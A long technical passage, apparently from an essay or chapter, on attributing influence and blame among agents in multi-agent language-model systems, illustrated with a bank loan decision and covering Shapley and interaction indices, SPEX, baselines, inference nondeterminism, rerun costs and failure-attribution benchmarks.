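The coefficients also separate the two-agent rules that had the same shares. "Both must object" is AB, which is only a joint effect. "Either may object" is A + B − AB, and the negative term means the second objection is redundant. The rule for referrals is A + B − 2AB, so each objection has an effect alone but the two cancel out together. An auditor who saw the coefficients for this rule wouldn't conclude that neither agent mattered.

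Language contains many effects like this. Kang and colleagues tested a model that rates whether a film review is positive, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair had a strongly positive one. When the researchers hid "never", the sentence's score fell from +0.98 to −0.96. This matches the coefficients, because hiding "never" removes every term that contains it, including the positive one for the pair, and leaves the negative one for "fails".

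### Stopping at pairs

A full list of effects has one coefficient for every combination of inputs, or about a million for 20 inputs. An *interaction index* shortens the list by covering only combinations up to a chosen size, such as pairs. Its definition must also specify how to treat the effects of larger combinations. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the values of an early index from Grabisch and Roubens don't add up to the outcome once the index includes pairs.

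The values of the Shapley–Taylor index, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), do add up to the total effect. The index keeps the exact Möbius coefficient for every combination below a chosen size, then divides the coefficient of each larger combination equally among the combinations of the chosen size within it. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares this to a Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a function, in which the early terms are exact and a final term contains the remainder.

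The index in *Faith-Shap* instead chooses the numbers that best predict the outcome for every combination of agents, while still adding up to the right total. If it includes only single agents, the result is the Shapley value. For the loan rule, with both indices stopping at pairs, the results are

| | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
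| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | omitted |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | omitted |

Both indices assign the pair B and C a negative number, which correctly reflects their partial redundancy. But the indices differ on single agents. Faith-Shap assigns 1/6 to B on its own, although B's objection alone never causes a refusal. Its numbers predict the outcomes better, however. If A and B object, for example, the correct value is 1. Faith-Shap predicts 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 5/6, and Shapley–Taylor predicts 2/3.

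So stopping at pairs brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because somebody has to choose how to divide what is left over. With three agents, all seven coefficients fit on one line, so there is little reason to stop at pairs. Somebody also still has to choose the value function. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that the Shapley–Taylor index, like SHAP, can give credit to an input the model ignores if the value function averages over people with matching inputs.

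### Finding the combinations among hundreds of inputs

Methods that check every possible combination become impractical at around 20 inputs, but a loan file may have hundreds of sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that the model's output is *sparse*, meaning that only a few combinations have much effect.

The method resembles pooled blood testing. If few people have a disease, a laboratory can mix samples from many people and test each mixture, because most mixtures will contain no infected sample or only one. SPEX applies the same idea to combinations of inputs:

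1. It hides carefully chosen sets of inputs and records the model's output for each. Adding and subtracting these outputs gives totals for whole groups of combinations.
2. Because few combinations matter, many groups contain only one with a large effect.
3. Further outputs, with the pattern of hidden inputs shifted, reveal which inputs belong to that combination. This step uses an error-correcting code, which engineers developed to recover messages from noisy signals.
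4. It subtracts the effects it has found from the other groups. Some of those now have only one large effect left, so the search continues.

SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. Each Fourier coefficient belongs to a set of inputs, and it is added when an even number of those inputs are present and subtracted when an odd number are. Calculating a Möbius coefficient for five inputs involves adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so small random errors can build up, while a Fourier coefficient is an average over outputs. An auditor can convert the results to Möbius coefficients afterwards.

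For 100 inputs, there are about 79 million combinations of up to five. SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model calls to search them.

Kang and colleagues tested the explanations by hiding inputs at random 10,000 times and measuring how much of the variation in the model's output each one predicted. For long inputs, SPEX predicted up to 20% better than methods that give each input one number. On questions whose answers depend on several sentences, it also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. In one text of 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX rated most important was exactly the three marked sentences. This agreement is encouraging, but a model can answer correctly from sentences that people didn't mark, so the test with hidden inputs is better evidence of what the model used.

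A second test shows what word combinations can add to an explanation. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, so that the trolley was heading *away* from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini got the resulting true-or-false question wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences acted together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

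Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the twenty thousand calls needed to explain one answer by about a factor of ten, using a second regularity. Important combinations are usually *hierarchical*, meaning that if three inputs matter together, pairs of them usually matter too. In samples from two tasks, they took the combinations with the largest coefficients and dropped one input at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations also had coefficients among the largest.

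ProxySPEX hides inputs at random and trains a series of small decision trees to predict the model's output. Trees are good at finding hierarchical effects because they split on one input first and then on others that matter given that split. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the output as well as the full set did.

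Butler and colleagues tested inputs of between 60 and 512 words, sentences or image patches. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better on average than linear weights fitted with LASSO, the technique ContextCite uses. Removing the inputs it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the linear weights. The largest budget they tested works out at about 5,300 calls for 100 sentences. With budgets of this size, the original SPEX often did no better than linear weights. (Both papers tested small models, so the gains may differ for the ones banks use now.)

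### When a short list isn't enough

Both methods depend on structure that may not exist. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the output isn't sparse. ProxySPEX did badly in simulations where only a few combinations of inputs mattered but smaller subsets of them didn't. The referral rule is the simplest example. If each agent objects at random half of the time, knowing only A's answer or only B's doesn't help predict a referral, so a tree that chooses one input at a time can't detect that either matters.

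An auditor can detect such a failure by testing the list on new random combinations, as both papers do. If the list predicts the outputs badly, the auditor shouldn't use it to explain the decision.

Even an accurate list may be hard to use. A bank can't give two hundred coefficients, some negative and some for groups of four or five inputs, as a reason in a letter. Both papers acknowledge that people find interactions slow or difficult to interpret and that better displays are needed. Their main experiments measure how well the lists predict a model's output, not whether a loan officer makes better decisions after reading one.

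Sometimes a decision rule is simple, but the form of the explanation makes it look complicated. Suppose nine agents vote and the bank refuses a loan if at least five object. Nine equal weights predict 67% of the variation in the outcome across all possible votes. The remaining 33% is spread over 247 larger combinations of agents, each with a non-zero Fourier coefficient. A full list of these would be accurate, but the bank could explain the whole rule by telling the applicant that it refuses a loan when at least five of the nine agents object.

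## What removing an agent means, and what it costs to test

When agents can only object or not object, an auditor can treat an absent agent as one that doesn't object. An agent that writes messages has no such obvious default. To measure how C's message about the payslip affected the refusal, an auditor has to decide what A would have received instead. That substitute is the baseline, and every measurement of influence depends on one.

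Even a multiplication shows this. Suppose a bank will lend at most x × y, where x is the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros and y is a multiple that agent A chooses. With x = 2 and y = 3, the limit is €6,000. The table shows how Shapley's rule splits that limit between x and y, starting from three different baselines.

| Baseline (x, y) | Limit at the baseline | With only x real | With only y real | Share of x | Share of y |
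|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 9 | −2 | 5 |

In the second row, the real income adds 1 if it comes first (from 1 to 2) and 3 if it comes second (from 3 to 6), which averages 2. The multiple adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages 3. In the last row, income has a negative share because this applicant earns less than the baseline.

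*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) says that inputs that are multiplied together should get equal shares, and that unequal shares are a sign of a bad baseline. It proposes learning the baseline from the model, and reports about 98% accuracy on 100 synthetic functions. A synthetic function can have a known correct baseline, but a bank has no obvious reason to compare its applicants with somebody who earns nothing. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) says that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the different ways of representing absence are not interchangeable.

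Comparing the applicant only with similar people doesn't avoid the problem. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that a baseline drawn from cases close to the one being explained gave non-zero shares only for functions with strong curvature or symmetry. If everyone in the comparison has nearly the same income, little difference is left to explain.

### Five substitutes for one message

For an agent, the substitute can be silence, a neutral message, a weaker model's answer, a fresh answer from the same model, or a corrected answer. In the weighted score, C told A that the income was €2,300, A gave a mark of 40, and the applicant got 52. The table below replaces only C's message to A, and keeps B's mark of 60 and C's own mark of 70. (A's new marks are invented.)

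| What A receives instead | A's mark | Score | Effect of the original message | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 47 | +5 | What if C had stayed silent? |
| "Payslip received" | 44 | 54 | −2 | What did the income figure itself change? |
| A weaker model's reading, €230 | 20 | 42 | +10 | Is C's model worth its price? |
| A fresh reading by C, again €2,300 | 40 | 52 | 0 | Was the applicant unlucky? |
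| The correct figure, €3,200 | 56 | 60 | −8 | Did the misreading cause the refusal? |

The same message helped the applicant by 10 points or hurt them by 8, depending on the comparison, and only the corrected figure leads to a loan.

These effects depend on A's reactions as well as on C's work. In the first row, A gives a low mark because it treats unverified income as a warning sign. Another model might take the income from the application form, or ask C again. If the bank wants to know the effect of switching C off for good, the auditor should tell A that nobody will be reading payslips, because the bank would tell it that too. If the bank wants to know what would have happened had C crashed that morning, the auditor should leave A's instructions unchanged.

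Neutral messages are also hard to write. "Income not verified" would worry a lender, and "Payslip received" might suggest that C had checked the payslip and found nothing wrong.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested how much these choices matter. They built teams of four or five language-model agents, some with an extra orchestrator agent that assigns the work. They then removed agents, changed their models, or improved their instructions. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents when there was an orchestrator. On a scale where 1 means all agents get equal credit and 0 means one agent gets all the credit, removal scored 0.58 and changing the model scored 0.93.

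Removal gives this result partly because a team can stop working without a particular agent. In the programming test, only one agent could write to the solution file. Without that agent, the team would score close to zero, no matter how bad the agent's code was. Some researchers assign a score of zero to a team that can't run, but Lu and colleagues point out that this mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

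Removing an agent can also help. In a test of office tasks, removing the agent with the worst effect raised the team's success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut its token use by 26.5%. But in a harder research test, removing even one agent made the results worse.

The strongest evidence for matching the baseline to the question comes from an experiment on improving instructions. Lu and colleagues chose one agent per team to improve. The team's success averaged 44.2% across their tests when they chose the agent by the effect of removing it, and 48.0% when they chose it by the effect of improving its instructions while leaving the others alone. An agent that a team can't do without may already be doing its job as well as it can.

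Similarly, giving three agents in a medical team a different model raised the team's score on ethics questions by 4 points without making its diagnoses less accurate. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. A manager who tested only removal might have concluded that those roles should be left unchanged.

On PlanCraft, asking a language model what would have happened without an agent used about a fifth as many tokens as actually removing agents. But the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. Using a stronger model as the judge didn't reliably help, as GPT-5.4 overestimated how well the incomplete teams would do by more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did.

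### Applicants who don't exist

Replacing one input at a time can create a case that never occurs. Suppose that, in the bank's records, every applicant with an employer has a payslip and nobody else does. Three models could then give the same decision on every past application but differ in how much of the credit for it goes to the employer and how much to the payslip. The baseline in this table is an applicant with neither.

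| The model lends if the applicant has | Share of "employer" | Share of "payslip" |
|---|---|---|
| An employer | 1 | 0 |
| A payslip | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The shares differ only because the models treat an employed person without a payslip differently. The bank's records contain no such person, so a model trained on them has no examples of that case to learn from, and its output there may be close to arbitrary.

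The auditor could average over real applicants instead, as SHAP does in principle. Both inputs would then get equal shares under all three models, because knowing one always reveals the other. This avoids the impossible applicant, but the auditor can no longer tell which input the model uses. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* also found that the choice between these two approaches greatly changed the shares when inputs were strongly correlated. As with the lender's possible use of gender, the right choice depends on whether the auditor wants to know what the model uses or what its outputs correlate with.

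Conversations have the same problem. If the auditor deletes C's message but leaves a later one in which A writes "as C noted, the income is low", the next agent reads a conversation that no working system would produce. Rerunning everything after the deletion avoids this, but then the auditor depends on the models behaving as they did before.

### Why the same call can give a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks a less likely one. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

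Part of the reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears because the computer doesn't keep enough digits to store it next to such a large number. A language model adds up huge quantities of numbers, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. If C assigns about the same probability to "2" and "3" as the first digit on a blurred payslip, rounding could decide whether it reads €2,300 or €3,200, and every later agent would then work from that figure.

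In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that software may add numbers in a different order when the size of a batch changes, a batch being the group of requests that a server processes together. For a given batch, the individual calculations can be repeatable (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The lab disputed that the main cause is chips doing many additions at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. Willison (2025) quotes its conclusion that batch size varies with the load on the server, and that this affects other kinds of chip as well as GPUs. A bank's answer may therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

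The lab solved this by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the lab then got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with about 61.5% overhead. The team behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

Several groups have since looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for repeatable output could force a whole batch onto the slower calculations and cut the server's throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it, and redoing only the parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a constant shape, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the lab's approach. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable arithmetic isn't enough if the software that schedules requests and stores partial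 results gives the model a different input. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several more schemes for text models, but found none that anyone had evaluated for image generators.

So anyone who controls the server can now get repeatable output, but a bank that uses a provider's service usually doesn't control the server. *LLM-42* observed in January that repeatable inference was still largely confined to debugging and verification. Shah notes that some leading models don't let customers set the temperature. His replay software therefore measures how often a model repeats its original action instead of assuming that it will. He also found that a model on his own machine replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed *seed* (the number that determines its random choices).

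This means an auditor can't confirm or refute the log by calling the model once more. If C reads €3,200 today, the bank may still have logged its original €2,300 correctly. The auditor needs many calls to learn how often each reading occurs, and has to make them before the provider retires the model. A bank that expects complaints could run these tests soon after refusing any applicant who falls just short of the pass mark, and keep the results. It could also use a model that it can run itself, and store both the model and the software that serves it.

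The auditor still needs reruns even if every run can be repeated exactly. If C reads €2,300 in 20 identical runs, the auditor learns no more than from one run. To find out whether the applicant was unlucky, the auditor has to let the random choices vary as they would in normal use.

### What the reruns cost

Exact Shapley values require a result for every coalition of agents. With n agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the one with nobody in it, and each needs several reruns:

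number of runs = 2ⁿ × reruns per coalition

Thirty reruns per coalition is a modest number. If a coalition leads to a refusal half the time, the standard error of the estimated refusal rate is still √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points.

| Agents | Coalitions | Runs for exact Shapley values | Runs for leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 240 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30,720 | 330 |
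| 20 | 1,048,576 | 31,457,280 | 630 |

If each run takes one minute and the runs are done one after another, the exact calculation for 20 agents would take about 60 years, while measuring leave-one-out effects for the same team would take ten and a half hours.

Lu and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is often good enough for ranking agents. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with Shapley rankings, depending on how the researchers replaced the agents, and it used between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. The two rankings agreed most when the team had an agent it couldn't work without. In the office test, where two agents had the same job, the correlation dropped to between 0.10 and 0.50. Jiang and colleagues report a medical case in which three agents had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 points but leave-one-out effects of 0, 8 and 0, so leave-one-out alone would have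 missed the first agent's contribution.

*Permutation sampling* keeps the Shapley value but estimates it from a sample of orders:

1. Put the agents in a random order.
2. Run the decision with substitutes for all of them.
3. Bring in the real agents one at a time, in that order, and run the decision again after each.
4. Record how much the outcome changed when each agent arrived.
5. Repeat with new orders, and average each agent's changes.

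The error falls with the square root of the number of orders:

standard error = s / √m

where m is the number of orders and s measures how much an agent's effect varies between them. Under the loan rule, B completes the refusal in one order out of six, so s is √(1/6 × 5/6), or 0.37. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.037 on a share of 0.167. Halving it to 0.019 takes 400 orders, and halving it again takes 1,600.

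For 20 agents, each order needs 21 runs, so 400 orders need 8,400 runs instead of 31 million. One run per coalition is enough, because averaging over many orders also averages out the randomness in the runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, an agent's effect is always between −1 and 1, so 400 orders guarantee a standard error of no more than 0.05. That limit equals the average share when 20 agents divide a total of 1, and shares get smaller as teams grow. To guarantee an error of 0.01 or less, the auditor would need 10,000 orders and 210,000 runs, which is hard to justify for one disputed loan.

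Better sampling helps a little. Shah pairs each random order with its reverse, so that an agent that arrives early in one arrives late in the other. By my calculation, this halves the number of runs needed to estimate A's share under the loan rule to a given precision. He decided against abandoning an order once the outcome seems settled, a common way to save runs, because it could skip a late step that mattered. Tracing influence through a single run, as Jiang and colleagues do, avoids most of the reruns but relies on a model's judgement of what came from where.

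### A million accounts in nine milliseconds

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns in a different way, by dividing up a formula instead of the behaviour of a running system. Researchers from four Shanghai institutions collected 14 days of public activity on the social network Bluesky in April 2026, covering 1,671,587 active users. These accounts stood in for the agents in a large simulation. For each of five topics, the researchers described every user by three numbers:

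reach = ln(1 + followers)
activity = ln(1 + posts on the topic)
resonance = ln(1 + replies received on the topic)

They then defined the "heat" of a topic as

heat = ln(1 + average reach × average activity × average resonance)

To divide the heat among users, they used the path integral that underlies integrated gradients, raising everyone's numbers from zero to their real values together. For this formula the integral has a simple solution:

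user's share = ⅓ × (share of total reach + share of total activity + share of total resonance)

The three averages play the same role in the product, so each gets a third of the credit, and each third is divided among users in proportion to their own numbers. The calculation needs only a few sums. For a million users it took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes to estimate Shapley values from 1,000 samples on the same computer.

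The researchers tested whether a small study would reach the same conclusions as a complete one. They compared all the users with panels of 100 drawn from the most visible 5%, a group a researcher might sample for convenience. The results for Mythos, a technology topic, were as follows.

| Users, ranked by followers | Everyone | Biased panel of 100 | Random panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
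| Next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% | 9.7% |
| Remaining 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 89.5% |

The two upper tiers together got 48% of the credit in the biased panel, compared with 24% at full scale. Their share in the random panel was too low, at about 10%.

The top 1%'s total credit rose in the biased panel because the panel contained so many of these popular users. Individually, they did not look more influential. About 19.5 of the panel's 100 members came from the top 1%, and together they got 11.3% of the credit, so each had a little over half of the panel's average. At full scale, a user in the top 1% had 3.7 times the average. The paper attributes the size of the gap mainly to how the panel was chosen.

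The biased panel gave the top 1% too much credit on all five topics and with all four outcome formulas the researchers tried. For heat, though, the excess on a single topic was about as large as the variation between panels.

### When rescaling can repair a small panel

It would be convenient if a researcher could correct the panel's results by multiplying every share by the same number. The paper proves that this always works if the outcome is an average of separate scores, one for each user. A user's share is then their own score divided by the total score. Moving from the panel to the whole population changes only the total, so every panel member's share changes by the same factor. (The proof measures scores from the baseline and assumes that neither total is zero.)

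It can fail when users' contributions interact. For example, if three users have values 1, 1 and 2, and the outcome is the sum of the products of every pair, the outcome is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 5. The path integral splits each product equally between its two users, as the zero baseline did for x × y.

| | User with value 1 | Other user with value 1 | User with value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share among all three | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
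| Share in a panel without the second user | 0.5 | not included | 0.5 |
| Factor needed to turn the full share into the panel share | 5/3 | not included | 5/4 |

No single factor can be both 5/3 and 5/4. (The paper also divides the outcome by the square of the number of users, which doesn't affect the shares.)

The theorem doesn't imply that rescaling fails for every outcome of this kind, so the researchers measured the mismatch left after the best possible rescaling, where 0 means none remains. It was practically 0 for a simple average, 0.10 to 0.30 for heat, and around 0.9 or higher for two measures of inequality between users. The biased panels still ranked their own members in almost exactly the right order.

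Rescaling is of limited use even where it works. To calculate the factor, the researcher needs the total for the whole population, which the small panel was meant to avoid computing. The corrected shares also cover only the 100 people in the panel, so the credit that belongs to the other 1.67 million remains unknown.

### What the million-agent result measures

The researchers chose the outcome formulas themselves, and the choice affects how much credit each user gets. At full scale, the top 1% got 2.1% of the credit under the simple average, 3.7% under heat, and 9.7% under the variance between users. None of these outcomes was an observed effect, such as a change in people's opinions. Heat includes follower counts by definition, so someone with many followers gets credit even if they never posted about the topic.

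The paper uses "drove" as shorthand for having a large share and makes no claim of counterfactual causation. If a popular user had left Bluesky, other people would probably have posted less or replied to somebody else. The formula holds everyone else's numbers fixed, so it can't account for this. An auditor could use the same shortcut to divide up a known scoring rule with a million inputs, but not to find out what a million language-model agents would have done without one of them.

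The researchers tested the method on simulations of agents. In two small ones, with 10 and 20 agents, it ranked agents much as sampled Shapley values did. Agreement was 0.80 and 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They haven't tested it on a million agents with an outcome from language models.

The choice of baseline also matters at this scale. In a sample of 10,000 Bluesky users, baselines of zero and of the average user gave almost identical rankings, but the ranking from a first-day baseline had an agreement of only 0.08 with the other two. The paper attributes this to daily fluctuations, but the baseline also changes what is being measured. A zero baseline credits users with everything they had, including followers they gained years ago, while a first-day baseline credits them only with what changed during the fortnight.

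## How influence weights can be checked

Suppose one method gives C's message about income 30% of the credit for a refusal and another gives it 5%. An auditor can't look up the right figure, because nobody knows the true influence of a message in a real decision. The auditor can only compare the weights with other evidence, such as the result of a new rerun or an expert's opinion. These comparisons test different things, so the same weights can pass one and fail another.

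### Predicting removals that nobody has tried

An auditor can use the weights to predict what will happen without a certain combination of factors, then remove that combination and compare the result with the prediction. The combination has to be one that wasn't tested when the weights were calculated, because weights usually match the runs that produced them.

Suppose A reads a payslip, a bank statement and a credit file. The payslip and the statement both seem to show €2,300, and the credit file lists missed repayments. With all three documents, A gives a mark low enough for a refusal in 80% of reruns. This stays at 80% when the auditor removes only the payslip or only the statement, and drops to 50% when the auditor removes only the credit file. The weights are therefore 0, 0 and 30 points. They look plausible, since missed repayments are a common reason to refuse a loan, and they match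 all four results exactly. The auditor then tries the four remaining combinations. (All the percentages are invented.)

| Documents left in | Predicted chance of refusal | Actual chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file only | 80% | 40% |
| Payslip only | 50% | 50% |
| Bank statement only | 50% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 10% |

A standard way to score such predictions is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average result)

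R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. Here the average is 37.5%, and R² is 1 − 3,200/1,075, or about −2. The weights do much worse than a constant guess because they don't reflect that the payslip and the statement duplicate each other.

The new combinations should be numerous and random, because an auditor who had tried only the two middle rows would have passed these weights. ContextCite and SPEX tested their weights on random combinations. Weights that pass describe how the system responds when somebody removes things. They may still be wrong about the effect of correcting a payslip, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many kinds of weights cannot be relied on to predict the effect of a small change.

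### Planting the cause

Researchers can also plant an error in a run and see whether a method finds it. Shah tested his replay software on planted causes, and AgenTracer was trained partly on planted errors. The largest collection is *Who&When Pro* (2026), with 12,326 failed runs. It replayed the start of a successful run exactly, then introduced an error and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the runs in which the error turned a success into a failure.

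That last condition makes the labels more reliable. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also plants errors, but labels the planted step as decisive whenever the run fails. Suppose a team fails 30% of the time without the planted error and 50% of the time with it. If the error never prevents a failure, 30 of every 50 failures would have happened anyway, and the label is wrong for those 30. Starting from a successful run reduces this problem, but the agents might still have failed on a second attempt from the same point without the error. Researchers can measure how often this happens by repeating that attempt several times.

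A method that passes can find errors of the kind somebody thought to plant. Natural errors may be harder to find, or simply different.

### Scrambling the model

A third check is to change the model and see whether the weights change too. The coefficients in the bank's scoring formula are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Compared with the average applicant, A contributed −15 points, B −6 and C 0. If the auditor reorders the coefficients to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the contributions should become −6, −10 and 0. A method that still returns −15 and −6 isn't measuring the formula. C's contribution stays at zero only because its mark equals the average, so the auditor should compare results for many applicants before failing a method.

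An auditor can test a method of measuring influence by replacing the numbers a language model learned in training with random ones. An auditor who can't do that can replace a whole agent. Suppose agent A received a message from agent C and wrote "Income €2,300, three missed repayments, mark 40". The auditor replaces A with code that prints this sentence whatever it receives. C's message now has no influence on the mark, but the log's text is unchanged. A method that reads only that text must give C the same credit in both cases, so it can't pass the test.

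Passing is a low bar. Weights with all their signs reversed would also change when the model does.

### Comparing methods with one another

Agreement between two methods is a useful check only when both estimate the same quantity, as when an auditor compares sampled Shapley values with exact ones. Methods that estimate different quantities can disagree without either being wrong, as Shapley shares and leave-one-out effects did about B. Even when the quantity is the same, two methods that use the same language model to identify where each sentence came from will share its mistakes.

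Methods with equal overall scores may also disagree about most individual cases. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared two ways of finding the turn at which 163 runs went wrong. GPT-4.1 was given everything up to each turn, while a simple classifier used only the words of the current turn. Each method found the correct turn in 82 runs, but both found it in only 36 of the same runs. If their successes had been independent, both would have been correct in about 41.

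### Asking a language model who was at fault

Many researchers now use a language model, called a judge, to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. The best-known test of such judges is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of agents. As in AgenTracer, each failure is attributed to the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, but in Who&When the term *decisive* applies to any such error, not just the earliest.

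Suppose C misread the payslip, and A then gave a mark of 40 when the bank's policy required 56 even for an income of €2,300. Correcting either error would have secured the loan, so both are decisive. Under the convention, the blame goes to C because its error came first. This gives every run a single answer and makes scoring easy, but an auditor would want to know about A's error too.

The definition describes what a correction would have done, but the labels record only annotators' beliefs about this. The annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

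Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the error.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

The best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent, achieved by reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for identifying the step, achieved by going step by step. In binary search, one wrong choice rules out the right answer. The judge has to choose between halves five times in a log of 32 steps, so a judge that chose correctly 70% of the time would find the error in only 17% of runs.

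The figure for agents is less impressive because the teams are small. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of these runs, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and nine have four. Picking an agent at random in those 121 runs would be right about 36% of the time.

### How much a fuller log helps

One reason for the low scores is that Who&When's logs show what agents wrote but not everything they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log. The researchers built a new test, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems. Its logs include each agent's full input and metadata such as the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's design. The researchers then hid parts of this information from a judge that could look up individual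 steps.

| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the full log improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points for agents and 13 for steps. They describe these as relative gains of 22% and 76%, and conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information, but the second percentage is larger because it starts from a lower score. The 13-point gain is about 29 more correct answers out of 220, which supports saving each agent's context as the agent received it.

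Even with a full log, the judge was wrong about the decisive step 70% of the time. Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. When the decisive step came in the first third of a run, the judge found it 8% of the time, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Mistakes in the original plan often showed up only much later. A misread payslip is also an early error, so a bank can expect judges to have trouble finding it.

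TraceElephant also assigns blame differently from Who&When. It looks for the step at which failure became inevitable, and treats a mistake as recoverable until an agent responsible for catching it misses it. Suppose the bank had a fourth agent that was supposed to compare C's figures with the payslip but missed the error. Who&When would blame C and TraceElephant would blame the checker, so a judge that always blamed the agent that made the original mistake would be right only on Who&When.

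### High scores in 2026, and shortcuts to them

Newer methods do better on Who&When. Zhang and colleagues report that their trained model, AgenTracer-8B, beat large commercial models by up to 18.18%. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports that a small model that writes no text found the right step more often than language-model judges and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claimed the best accuracy in identifying steps on both parts of the benchmark, but all the methods in its comparison were still much less accurate at identifying steps than agents.

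The highest scores come from tests with planted errors, and Xu and Gao show why these scores are misleading. They studied 311 runs from *Who&When Pro* in which the agent ALFAgent plays a text-based game. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs, while two much smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels found it in 99.7% to 100%.

The small models had learned a side effect of how the researchers planted the errors. ALFAgent normally writes out its reasoning at each step, but in these runs the reasoning stopped after the planted error. Choosing the last step that has any reasoning, without reading it, gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with relevant reasoning, the smaller of the two models lost about 98 points, the larger lost 31 to 36, and GPT-4.1 lost 4.

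The wording of the planted errors also revealed them. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. Spotting that contradiction should require comparing the two steps, but a classifier that scored each step separately found the error in all 311 runs, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another system. Xu and Gao acknowledge that some steps may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it without reading the other steps.

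Natural failures give a different picture. The 163 runs in the earlier comparison come from a benchmark called AFTraj, which mixes the two kinds.

| Share of runs in which the method found the right turn | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
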